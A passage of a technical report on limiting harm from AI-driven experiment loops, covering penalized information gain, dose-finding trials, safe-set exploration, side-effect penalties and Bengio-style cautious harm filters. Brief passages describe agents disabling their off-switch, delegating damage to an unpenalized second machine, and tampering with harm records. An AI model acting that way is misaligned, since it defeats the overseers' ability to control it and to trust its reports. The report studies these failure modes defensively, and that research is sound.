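Subtracting expected harm from expected information gain requires a weight, λ, that sets how many bits one unit of harm counts for, and there is no obvious way to choose it. If one unit of harm is a particular disaster, expected harm is the probability of that disaster. The selector will then accept up to a 1% chance of disaster for one bit of information at λ = 100, and up to a 0.01% chance at λ = 10,000.

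A fixed target with a finite starting entropy makes the problem easier, because no experiment can have an EIG above that entropy. If there are 10 bits to learn, the maximum EIG is 10 bits. Once λ exceeds 10,000, any experiment with a harm probability of at least 0.001 has a penalty of more than 10 bits, so it scores lower than doing nothing.

The ceiling also limits the harm from the whole campaign. If doing nothing is always an option with a score of zero, a one-step selector runs an experiment only when λ times its expected harm is no greater than its EIG. Adding up all the rounds gives

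λ × total expected harm ≤ total EIG ≤ 10 bits

At a price of 10,000, the total expected harm is at most 0.001, even over thousands of experiments. The same limit applies to a planned selector, because its best plan must score at least as well as doing nothing throughout. This is a safeguard, but it limits expected harm as calculated by the predictor, so it is only as good as the predictor's estimates.

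A high penalty on harm magnifies small errors in the harm estimates. At 10,000 bits per unit of harm, overestimating harm by 0.0001 lowers a harmless experiment's score by one bit, which is more than most experiments in this report could gain. A laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without an accident to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the true risk was below 0.0001.

Underestimates of harm are more dangerous, because the selector picks the experiment with the highest score and an overlooked harm raises the score. Suppose a thousand candidate experiments each offer one bit and each have a 0.001 chance of disaster. The correct score is −9 bits for all of them. If the predictor misses the danger in just ten, those ten score 1 bit and the selector picks one of them. The chosen experiment's score is then 10 bits too high, even if the average error across the thousand is tiny.

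### Targets that can outbid any price

The limit on total harm disappears if there is no finite bound on how much there is to learn about the target. Suppose θ includes the results of random events that the system can trigger, as in the coin-flip example, and each event gives one bit and carries a 0.00005 chance of disaster. At λ = 10,000, the penalty is half a bit, so each event has a net score of half a bit, no matter how many came before. After 20,000 events, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

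A single large experiment can have the same result. One that triggered a million random events and was certain to cause the disaster would score 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000 bits. Raising the penalty a thousandfold would rule out that experiment, but not one that triggered a thousand times as many events.

The information available about a physical constant with a continuous range of possible values also has no finite bound, but such a target is much less dangerous. To gain 10,000 bits about one constant, a laboratory would have to measure about 3,000 more decimal places. In the charged-particle example, each extra bit requires roughly double the field, and the harm from such fields would normally grow much faster than the information. The worst targets can keep supplying bits at a steady rate. Faulty bookkeeping can make a safe target behave the same way, since a selector that gets credit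 for relearning erased data can collect more credit than the target's information limit without learning anything new.

### Doses with a penalty for toxicity

Medicine has the most experience with such penalties. The unpenalized design for learning a toxicity curve gave half the patients a dose that was toxic to about four in five of those who received it. In *Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu instead look for doses that give accurate estimates while respecting the ethical concern that trial patients should receive safe and effective treatment.

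Their penalty, as *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) restates it, is

penalty = (chance of benefit)^−a × (1 − chance of toxicity)^−b

where a and b set how heavily a lack of benefit and toxicity count. The design maximizes information divided by the average penalty. Setting both exponents to zero restores the unpenalized design. With both at 1, a dose that helps 95% of patients and poisons 80% has a penalty of 5.3, while a dose that helps 10% and poisons 2% has a penalty of 10.2. Equal exponents thus make the nearly useless dose almost twice as bad as the poisonous one, which few doctors would accept. The exchange-rate problem is still there, hidden in the exponents.

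Applying only the toxicity part to the earlier logistic example shows what a penalty achieves. Each row gives the best pair of doses for one value of b, with enough patients to learn as much as 100 patients would reveal under the unpenalized design:

| Exponent b | Toxicity at the two doses | Share of patients on the higher dose | Patients needed | Toxic reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% and 82% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
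| 1 | 9% and 58% | 31% | 130 | 31 |
| 3 | 4% and 36% | 23% | 217 | 25 |
| 10 | 2% and 15% | 18% | 538 | 22 |

A light penalty prevents 19 toxic reactions but requires 30 extra patients. Raising it from 3 to 10 prevents only three more reactions and requires 321 extra patients. *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding* (Pronzato, 2009) shows more generally that, for suitable cost functions, a large enough penalty concentrates the doses around the points of lowest cost. If the cost function measures only toxicity, those doses are too weak to harm patients or to treat them. The penalty therefore has to include lack of benefit if the trial is meant to help its patients.

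Wheeler (2013), in *A novel Bayesian method for dual-agent Phase I dose-escalation studies*, proposed a penalized design for trials of two cancer drugs given together, where a combination can be dangerous even if each drug is within its own safe limit. The penalty keeps the chosen combinations near a target rate of toxicity. *TODO* (2025), a design for comparing several doses, gives clinicians a simpler formula. It scores each dose as the rate of benefit minus ρ times the rate of toxicity, which makes the weight on toxicity explicit and open to debate. Suppose a stronger dose helps 50% of patients and causes toxicity in 30%, while a weaker dose helps 35% and causes toxicity in 10%. The stronger dose scores higher if ρ is below 0.75, and the weaker dose scores higher if ρ is above it.

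*Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* also shows that someone has to decide whose harm counts. Its trial simulations penalize toxicity in patients, but in its laboratory work on sea urchin embryos, the researchers reserved 22.5% of one round of observations for a dose high enough to kill every embryo, because they wanted data at that end of the dose-response curve.

### Learning can reduce harm

Giving each patient the dose that currently looks best, regardless of how informative that dose is, can go badly wrong even though it seems kinder. Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) found this when they simulated the policy 10,000 times in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*. An early run of misleading results can lead to the wrong dose, and repeating that dose never produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

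In the hardest case with continuous responses, benefit rises and then falls with the dose, and the well-meaning policy starts with three patients. Under that policy, 11.3% of the simulated trials were stuck at the edge of the permitted range after 100 patients, and 10.9% were still stuck after 400. None of the trials with a penalized information-seeking design got stuck. The penalty was based on the squared distance from the best dose, and its average total over 400 patients was 71.1 for the well-meaning policy and 7.2 for the penalized design. With twelve starting patients, the totals were 29.1 and 4.9. This measure treats a dose that is too low as being as bad as one that is too high, so the totals do not show how many patients were poisoned. In simpler cases with a larger starting group, the two approaches did about equally well.

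The penalized design aims for the most information per unit of penalty over the whole trial. When it picks the next dose, it subtracts a penalty multiplied by a weight that it adjusts as the trial goes on. The weight is proportional to the number of unknown parameters divided by the average penalty so far. With two unknowns, an average penalty of 0.1 per patient gives a weight of 20, and an average of 0.5 gives a weight of 4. The design therefore gives further harm less weight when the trial has already done a lot of harm. This makes sense if the aim is a good ratio, since one more bad dose changes a bad average by a smaller percentage, but it would be a strange rule for a safety system.

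*Penalized and response-adaptive optimal designs. Application to dose finding* proves that, under its assumptions, a trial's estimates still converge to the true values when the design includes penalties and picks each dose using the results so far.

### Pricing overdoses

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a different method in 1998, escalation with overdose control. Cancer researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which an agreed share of patients, often a third, have severe toxic reactions. In this method, each patient gets a dose that has a fixed probability, such as 25%, of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, based on current estimates.

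The rule is equivalent to minimizing a loss that adds 0.75 for each unit of dose above the limit and 0.25 for each unit below it, so the penalty for an overdose is three times that for an underdose of the same size. The loss has no term for information, so the trial provides information only through doses it would have given anyway.

Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I Cancer Trials*, compared this rule with several others in 2,000 simulated trials of a colon cancer drug, with 24 patients each:

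| How the trial picks doses | Patients with severe toxicity | Patients dosed above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the limit | 36% | 63% |
| Overdose control | 26% | 20% |
| Most information about the curve's steepness | 23% | 12% |
| Most information, with a cap on the risk of overdose | 14% | 4% |

The information-seeking designs caused fewer overdoses than the design that gave everyone the best estimate, and fewer even than overdose control. The researchers had limited all doses to a range whose lower end they believed was safe, and low doses were often informative. But low doses do little for a tumour, and both information-seeking designs scored worse than overdose control on a measure that penalized underdosing as well as overdosing. The best-estimate design gave the most accurate final answer of the four, with an error about 14% smaller than overdose control's.

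The results also depended on the predictor's starting beliefs. When the true limit was near the bottom of the range the researchers considered plausible, overdose control gave 46% of patients too much, compared with 20% in the earlier test. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since a lower limit is easier to exceed, but the penalty for an overdose was the same in both tests and could not compensate for a prior that was too optimistic. Starting with a cautious stage that raised doses step by step reduced the overdose rate from 39% to 33% for a design that also planned ahead.

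### Disturbing a factory as little as possible

Chemical engineers face a similar problem when they need a model to control a working plant. They adjust valves or heaters and record how the plant responds. Larger adjustments produce a clearer response but can spoil the product. In 2003, Daniel Rivera and colleagues described "plant-friendly" identification as a challenge for the process industries. A plant-friendly test is short, makes small and infrequent changes to the inputs, and keeps the outputs close to their normal values.

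One index of friendliness scores an input by how often it changes, from 0 if it changes at every step to 100 if it never changes. Engineers learn almost nothing from a constant input about how the plant responds to changes, so the index is useful only alongside a measure of information.

When the response is proportional to the input, a long, gentle test can provide as much information as a short, forceful one, as in the charged-particle example. The two tests are equally harmful if harm depends on the total energy put into the plant, which is proportional to the number of readings times the square of the input strength, but the long test is much less harmful if harm comes mostly from large deviations. A selector that compares single readings would miss the long test even with a penalty for harm, unless the list of candidates included it.

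In 2006, Xavier Bombois and colleagues reversed the problem with a "least costly" approach. It starts with the model accuracy that a controller needs, then looks for a test that achieves it while minimizing a combination of test signal size and disturbance to the product. This removes the need for an exchange rate between bits of information and spoiled batches. The campaign can also end once the model meets the requirement, because further accuracy has no value. The approach works best when people know what they need the model for, as they usually do in a factory but often don't in basic research.

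### Penalties for side effects

Dose-finding and process control work with a short list of known harms, but an experiment loop with wider powers could do harm that nobody had listed. If the score counted all harm in the world, then at λ = 10,000, reducing the probability of some unrelated disaster from 0.002 to 0.001 would be worth 10 bits, as much as answering the loop's whole scientific question. A planned selector might then neglect the experiments and look for disasters to prevent. To count only the harm that the loop causes, a designer has to specify what would have happened otherwise.

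AI researchers have tried to include harm in an agent's score by penalizing side effects in general. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which compares the states of the world that the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty is high. If the agent only moves the vase to another shelf, the penalty is small because it can move the vase back.

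Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a list of states. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after waiting. The penalty is the average size of the difference:

penalty = average over goals of |value after acting − value after waiting|

The goals can be random because breaking things tends to change how well an agent can achieve many different goals. Taking the absolute value means the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

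Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, small games on a board of squares. In one gridworld, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or more slowly by pushing it somewhere it could be retrieved. Agents with either penalty took the longer route. In another gridworld, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Attainable utility preservation prevented this, but relative reachability didn't, because disabling the switch kept options open. In 2020, Turner and colleagues also tested their penalty in SafeLife, a more complicated game with patterns that grow and change. The penalty prevented many side effects with only a modest loss of efficiency.

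The choice of baseline can cause well-known failures. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a person eating a meal. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In one gridworld, Krakovna's agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with waiting for one step avoids both problems but can miss effects that appear later. An agent might also build a second machine that has no such penalty and let it do the damage.

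These published tests gave agents an ordinary task, such as reaching a square, and no published test appears to have used expected information gain as the reward. The penalty would probably help with some of the problems described earlier. Dissolving a meteorite removes options, so the penalty would apply even if no future scan could add information about θ. Building a powerful instrument increases what the agent can do, so attainable utility preservation would discourage that too.

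But reachability can be a poor measure of what a sample is worth. Suppose a laboratory has four rare samples, each either intact or destroyed, which makes 16 possible states. Destroying the first sample makes half of them unreachable, a penalty of 0.5. Destroying the second, third and fourth adds 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Destroying the last surviving sample therefore adds the smallest penalty, although most curators would try hardest to protect it. A designer could give some states more weight, but would then be deciding what is valuable, which the method was meant to avoid.

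Attainable utility preservation could also penalize learning. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to open a safe on the first try, and the safe has 1,024 possible combinations. An experiment that reveals the combination gives 10 bits and raises the agent's chance of success from about 0.1% to 100%. If the penalty accounts for the agent's knowledge, it will be large even though the safe hasn't changed. A designer could calculate the penalty as if the agent's knowledge stayed fixed, but then it wouldn't apply to gaining dangerous knowledge either.

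### When "risk" means an uninformative result

Two papers from 2026 describe methods for "risk-aware" experimental design, but they address statistical risk rather than the harm an experiment might cause.

In *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, Shen and Huan (2026) subtract λ times the variance of the information gain from its expected value. Their formula resembles the one at the start of this section, but it penalizes unpredictable gains. In one example, one sensor helps locate the source of a contaminant in a square area. A sensor in a corner gives the most information on average, but sometimes gives very little. As λ rises, the best location moves to the middle of an edge and then toward the interior, where the gain is slightly lower on average but more reliable.

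Another of their examples has the same form as the charged-particle experiment, with settings from 0 to 3. EIG keeps rising with the setting, while the variance levels off at around 2, so for moderate values of λ the best setting is still the strongest one allowed. The penalty would not protect a patient either, because the variance depends only on probabilities. Swapping recovery and death leaves both the variance and EIG unchanged.

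The method in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Jakeman, White and colleagues, 2026) does take account of what outcomes mean. It looks for measurements that reduce uncertainty about important predictions, and it can give extra weight to dangerous values, such as a contaminant concentration above a legal limit. In a simulated water-quality problem, its designs did much better by this standard than designs chosen by EIG about the model's parameters, which were statistically indistinguishable from a random allocation. Better measurements could help people avoid a dangerous concentration. But if taking a measurement released some of the contaminant, the formula would not subtract the damage and would count the release only through its effect on what the researchers could predict.

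### Information for a stated decision

A more thorough change is to score an experiment by how much it would improve a decision instead of by how many bits it would yield. The value of information, which Ronald Howard set out for decision analysis in 1966, is the expected result of deciding after the experiment minus the expected result of deciding without it. The experiment's own harm is measured on the same scale, so the score doesn't need an exchange rate between harm and bits.

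Take the disputed drug from the last section, which is equally likely to be harmless or lethal, and which the laboratory can test on a volunteer or, with 95% accuracy, on a cell culture. If the drug is harmless, adopting it will save B lives. If it is lethal, adopting it will kill 10 people before anyone withdraws it. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, minus lives lost, when the decision follows each test:

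| Lives saved if harmless (B) | Adopt without testing | Cell test, then decide | Volunteer, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

EIG is higher for the volunteer test in every row. The value of information is higher for the cell test when B is below 10. When B is 5, running the cell test first and giving the drug to a volunteer only if the cells survive is better than either test alone, and is worth 2.35 lives. When B is 20, the volunteer test is worth more than the cell test, despite a 50% chance of killing the volunteer. The calculation counts the volunteer's death but does not forbid the test, and it assumes that one person's life can be traded against the lives of others.

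*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) applies the same idea to cancer trials. It chooses each dose to minimize the expected loss for the current patient plus λ times the expected loss for the next one, who will get the best dose according to the updated estimates. Information counts only if it helps that next patient. A higher λ allows more expected harm to the current patient in exchange for information, which leads to more experimentation.

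In 10,000 simulated trials, setting λ to 4 reduced the share of patients dosed above the limit to 27%, compared with 37% for a version of overdose control that allowed more risk as the trial went on. The final estimates were also slightly more accurate. Because it experimented, however, the design raised the dose after a toxic reaction or lowered it after a patient tolerated one in about 14% of steps. The comparison method almost never did this. In one test with a drug that was more toxic than expected, the design with a smaller λ gave 89% of patients too much, compared with 73% for the comparison method, although the rate of severe toxicity was less than two percentage points higher.

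The main difficulty is specifying the decision and the utility function, which assigns a value to every relevant outcome. A trial can define a loss in terms of dose because everyone knows what the trial is for. In an open-ended physics or biology campaign, nobody knows which future decisions the results will affect, and the score gives no value to an experiment that affects no listed decision. The utility function also has to include the experiment's effects on everything people care about. If it leaves out the lake beside the furnace, the score won't count polluting the lake as a harm.

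Scoring experiments by the value of information also makes the selector an agent with explicit preferences about the world. It no longer treats recovery and death alike, but a planned selector would steer toward whatever the utility function rewards, even where that function is wrong. Penalized EIG has the same drawback to the extent that its harm term is wrong. Both methods require designers to specify correctly what would be good or bad.

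## Safe sets, harm filters and human approval

Under a penalty for harm, the selector can still choose a dangerous experiment if the expected information gain is large enough. A limit removes dangerous experiments before the selector compares scores, however much information they would provide. Designers still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, but they don't have to convert harm into bits. They also need a way to tell which experiments are dangerous without running them.

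### Expanding from a known safe setting

Engineers who tune machines by trial and error often face this problem. In 2015, Jens Schreiter and colleagues, and separately Yanan Sui and colleagues, whose method is known as SafeOpt, published the approach that most later work follows. In each experiment, the laboratory measures a safety margin as well as the response it wants to learn about. For a pressure vessel, the margin could be the gap between the current pressure and the highest pressure the vessel can withstand. The software then works in a cycle:

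1. People supply at least one setting they already know is safe.
2. A Gaussian process, the kind of model used earlier for temperature maps, predicts the margin at every untried setting.
3. The software keeps only the settings where even a pessimistic prediction of the margin is above zero. These form the safe set.
4. The selector picks the most informative setting in the safe set, the laboratory runs it, and the new readings go back into step 2.

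Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, write the condition in step 3 as

μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ 0

where μ(x) is the expected margin at setting x, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and β sets how pessimistic the prediction is.

Suppose a dial has settings 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before any readings, the margin at each setting has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between margins is 0.8 for neighbouring settings, 0.64 for settings two apart, and so on. Readings are exact, β is 2, and people know that setting 0 is safe.

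| Latest reading | Setting considered | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Pessimistic margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 at setting 0 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 2.0 at setting 0 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.77 | −0.26 | No |
| 1.8 at setting 1 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1.4 at setting 2 | 3 | 1.12 | 0.60 | −0.08 | No |

Without the limit, the selector would go straight to the far end of the dial, where its predictions are most uncertain. With the limit, it moves one setting at a time and stops at 2. The software will never try setting 3, even though the model estimates only a 3% chance that it is unsafe.

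The methods differ in how they choose within the safe set. Schreiter and colleagues pick the setting where the model is most uncertain. SafeOpt, which also looks for the best-performing setting, explores near the edge of the safe set, where a reading is most likely to expand it. Bottero and colleagues use information gain about safety. Their software picks the safe setting where a reading would give the most information about whether some other setting is safe. In the disputed-drug example, an information score about safety favoured giving the drug to a volunteer, but here the software has to learn about dangerous settings from safe ones. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually falls below any chosen level.

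In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) extend the method to machines whose response depends on recent inputs as well as current ones. Their software plans a short path through the settings and requires the whole path to be safe with a chosen probability. They point out that if the software required certainty, it would never leave its starting region.

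Safe sets have worked on real machines. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) reports a test of Colsafe, a safe-set method, on a Franka robot arm. The researchers tuned three stiffness settings, each between 0 and 1.2 times a reference value from the manufacturer. They started from the manufacturer's controller and checked progress after every five experiments. Colsafe had no failures and improved the arm's performance faster than SafeOpt did. Because the goal was better performance, the test supports using safe sets but doesn't show what happens when an information score favors experiments at or beyond the safe set's boundary.

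### When the safety model is wrong

The accuracy of the pessimistic prediction depends on the model behind it. Suppose the software assumes a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring settings on the dial, but the true correlation is 0.5. After the first reading, the software calculates a 0.4% chance that setting 1 is unsafe, when the correct figure is about 12%.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that this is a common problem in practice. SafeOpt's mathematical guarantees require a value of β that depends on how complex the unknown function is, and engineers currently have no reliable way to bound that complexity. The implementations Fiedler and colleagues know of use a constant instead, usually 2, and so lose the guarantees. In their simulations, both the constant and a wrong bound on complexity led to safety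 violations. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such shortcuts may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, but also cites a case in which badly chosen model settings led to violations.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler rule that needs only upper bounds on the measurement error and on how fast the margin can change. If the margin reads 2, the reading is wrong by at most 0.2, and the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit of the dial, then every setting within 3.6 units of the measured one is safe. An engineer can often estimate the maximum rate from physics or a good simulation. But if the true rate were 1 per unit, the margin could run out after 1.8 units.

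Other researchers have tried to make the guarantees more robust or extend them. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows in simulation that older methods can choose unsafe settings when measurement errors are occasionally very large. It also derives limits that kept the choices safe in the same simulation. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a system that starts in a known safe set can explore its dynamics as fully as safety allows in bounded time. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a related method collected informative data from a three-tank process with no observed violations, but it had not yet been tested on hardware.

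Other tests have found some safety violations. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) compared two ways of choosing experiments on the fuel-rail pressure of an engine. When the software chose the most uncertain points, 2.5% were unsafe. Choosing points for how much they would improve predictions overall reduced this to 0.8% and produced a more accurate final model.

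All these methods need measurements at safe settings to help predict where the danger begins. Pressure in a vessel rises before the vessel bursts, so safe readings help to predict the limit. A mixture that is stable up to one concentration and explodes just above it may give no such warning. Dissolving a meteorite has no safe version to start from, and a safe set defined only by pressure would allow it.

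### A filter that listens to the most worried theory

Where no sensor can detect the danger, designers can use a harm filter like the one Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 Scientist AI proposal. People would describe unacceptable outcomes in ordinary language, which is always somewhat ambiguous, so the filter considers several plausible readings and estimates the probability that the experiment violates at least one of them. The system can refer doubtful cases to a person instead of blocking them.

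The predictor may find several theories plausible that disagree about the harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If their estimates of harm are averaged, the others could outweigh the member who is right, but using the highest estimate is safe as long as that member is on the committee.

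They choose the committee by ranking the theories from most to least probable. A theory gets a seat if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. For example, with α = 0.05:

| Theory | Probability | Seat on the committee? | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | Yes | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | Yes | 80% |
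| 4 | 1% | No | 0.1% |

The average estimate is 7.3%, and the cautious estimate is 80%.

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying on the committee. Misleading data can lower its probability, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that the chance of its probability ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times that starting value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the committee throughout the campaign and the cautious estimate is never below the true risk. This holds even when earlier results affect which data come next, as they do in an experiment loop.

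The guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a thousand and the designers want to be 95% sure of keeping it, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with a probability of only one in 20,000 can then block an experiment. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory wasn't among the predictor's theories.

The researchers tested the filter on a game with ten levers and up to 25 turns. Pulling a lever gave a random reward, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each version of the filter. With a small α, the filter rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a filter that averaged over the theories. The researchers list limiting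 the filter's overcaution as an open problem.

They also consider a system that tampers with the records of harm. One theory may predict whether harm happens, while another predicts whether someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so a small enough α keeps both on the committee. If tampering itself counts as harm, the first theory will predict harm from any plan to tamper, and the filter can block the plan before the first attempt. A filter trained only to match the records might miss the plan.

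### The filter and the score disagree most about the same experiments

The cautious estimate exceeds the true risk by the most when plausible theories disagree about the harm. The same disagreement makes an experiment informative. For two equally likely theories, both on the committee, the last column gives the EIG from seeing whether harm occurs:

| Chance of harm under theory 1 | Chance of harm under theory 2 | Average estimate | Cautious estimate | EIG (bits) |
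|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 20% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |

If theory 1 is true, the cautious estimate is exactly right in the first two rows, 19 percentage points too high in the third and 100 points too high in the last.

For two equally likely theories, Pinsker's inequality implies that the EIG is at least 0.72 times the square of the gap between their harm estimates, so a gap of 50 percentage points guarantees at least 0.18 bits. If a cautious filter blocks an experiment because it greatly overestimates the harm, it is therefore blocking something informative, provided that the harm would be visible and the target includes which theory is true.

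An experiment can have high expected information gain and still pass the harm filter. The theories about the metal's melting point disagree completely about whether the sample will be liquid at 350°C, but both predict that heating it will be harmless, so the filter allows the experiment. The filter and the score conflict only when the uncertainty is about whether the experiment is harmful.

Safer experiments can sometimes resolve the conflict. In the drug example, the laboratory could run a test on cell cultures that is 95% accurate. After one reassuring result, the theory that the drug is lethal still has a probability of 5%, just enough to keep it in the committee at α = 0.05, so the cautious estimate stays at 100%. A second, independent reassuring result lowers that probability to 0.3%, which removes the theory from the committee, and the filter allows the drug. With α = 0.001, the laboratory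 would need three such results. The filter therefore requires the laboratory to do the safer tests first.

### Small risks add up

A limit on each experiment doesn't limit the risk of a whole campaign. If a filter allows a 0.1% chance of harm per experiment, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 experiments is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The lever game shows the same effect on a smaller scale. One filter used the true theory, so its harm estimates were perfect. When it allowed any lever with a risk of up to 10%, explosions were still common. The researchers calculate that 25 pulls at exactly that risk would give a 93% chance of an explosion.

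The most direct fix is to divide the permitted risk among the experiments. Zimmer and colleagues prove that limiting each of N paths to a failure probability of δ/N keeps the whole campaign's failure probability within δ, assuming the model's uncertainty is accurate. With a 1% limit on a campaign of 1,000 experiments, each may have a risk of at most 0.001%. This works even if the risks aren't independent, since the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

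An open-ended campaign has no fixed number of experiments, N. A designer could instead give it a total risk allowance and subtract each experiment's estimated risk until nothing is left. The designer could also halve the risk limit for each successive experiment, so that the limits never add up to more than the total. With a total of 1%, the limit for the tenth experiment would be about 0.001%, and the campaign would soon have to stop or run only experiments that were almost certainly harmless.

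Risks that come from shared ignorance add up differently. Suppose the 0.1% means that every experiment of this type is harmful under one theory, which has a probability of 0.1%, and that none is harmful under the others. The chance of at least one harm is then 0.1% however many experiments the laboratory runs. But if that theory is true, the first experiment does harm, and so does every later one until somebody detects the harm. A filter that reports a single percentage doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of risk.

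### Sampling instead of maximizing

The experiment generator in the Scientist AI proposal samples experiments instead of always taking the highest score, which could be safer. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the only hazardous one scores 5 bits while the other 999 score 1 bit each. A maximizer picks the hazardous experiment first, while a generator that samples in proportion to the scores has a 5/1,004 chance, or about 0.5%, of picking it on the first draw.

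If the scores stay the same, however, the chance of picking the hazardous experiment at least once is 39% after 100 rounds and over 99% after 1,000, so sampling delays the experiment but doesn't rule it out. Sampling also gives up most of the available information, since the experiments it picks average 1.02 bits instead of 5.

The protection depends on hazardous experiments being rare. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were hazardous and scored 5 bits each, the generator would pick one of them 36% of the time. The protection also weakens as the generator favours high scores more strongly. If it sampled in proportion to the fourth power of the score, it would pick the single hazardous experiment 38% of the time. Bengio and colleagues note that adjusting this preference can turn such a generator into an approximate optimizer. A developer who did so to speed up discovery would also remove most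 of the protection.

Sampling can be more dangerous than maximizing. If the hazardous experiment scored 0.5 bits, a maximizer would never pick it as long as the others scored 1 bit. The generator would pick it 0.05% of the time, which gives a 39% chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 rounds. Adding a filter to the generator prevents this if the filter recognizes the hazard.

### Letting people explore

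Another option is to let people choose the risky experiments. Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. When Mentee expects to learn a lot by watching, it hands control to a human mentor. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. Information gain thus determines when the agent hands over control, but not what anyone does to get the information.

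Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about how the world works and how its mentor behaves, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of asking for help falls toward zero and that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. In the grid with traps described earlier, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

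These guarantees don't make Mentee safe overall. It could still end up in a disaster while pursuing reward if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. The mentor also has to be trustworthy and competent. An experiment loop that worked this way would explore only what its human researchers would try, and might miss discoveries that no person would think to look for.

Many laboratories would find it more natural to let software propose experiments and people approve them. Cohen and colleagues think this arrangement is better when people can reliably recognize danger, because it interferes least with the agent's work. But they doubt that people always can. A mentor might avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if someone else proposed it. For example, a chemist who designs her own experiments mostly stays with reactions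 she understands, but if she reviews proposals from software that searches millions of reactions, many will involve chemistry she doesn't understand.

Approval also lets small risks accumulate. Suppose 1% of proposals are hazardous and a reviewer catches 90% of those. Each proposal then has a 0.1% chance of being a hazard the reviewer misses, and the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 proposals is again 63%. The reviewer also has to stay alert while reading roughly 990 harmless proposals.

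### Signals to stop and ask

Software can help by warning people when a problem is beyond its abilities. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) describes CARTOGRAPH, a system that selects experiments, determines when a question is settled, and endorses no theory if none fits the data well enough. In tests with three drug-processing mechanisms missing from its library, it first settled on a wrong theory, then withdrew that conclusion as more data came in.

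Shah and Kartik also used the refusal test to check 40 claims from A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes new materials. The test flagged all four claims that a later manual analysis found inconclusive, and four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed. The result is encouraging, but with only four inconclusive claims, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 50%.

They describe the signal as a way to "stop and escalate", but in their published algorithm the loop only flags the problem and continues, so a laboratory would have to add a rule that halts the equipment. The signal also detects wrong theories rather than dangerous experiments, so it would not flag an explosion that the theory predicted correctly.

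A test of fit could also miss a wrong theory if the loop keeps repeating one kind of experiment. In the example of the particle and the wall, every reading at the strongest field fitted the wrong charge very well, so the test would not reveal the error until someone tried weaker fields.

### Checks in autonomous laboratories

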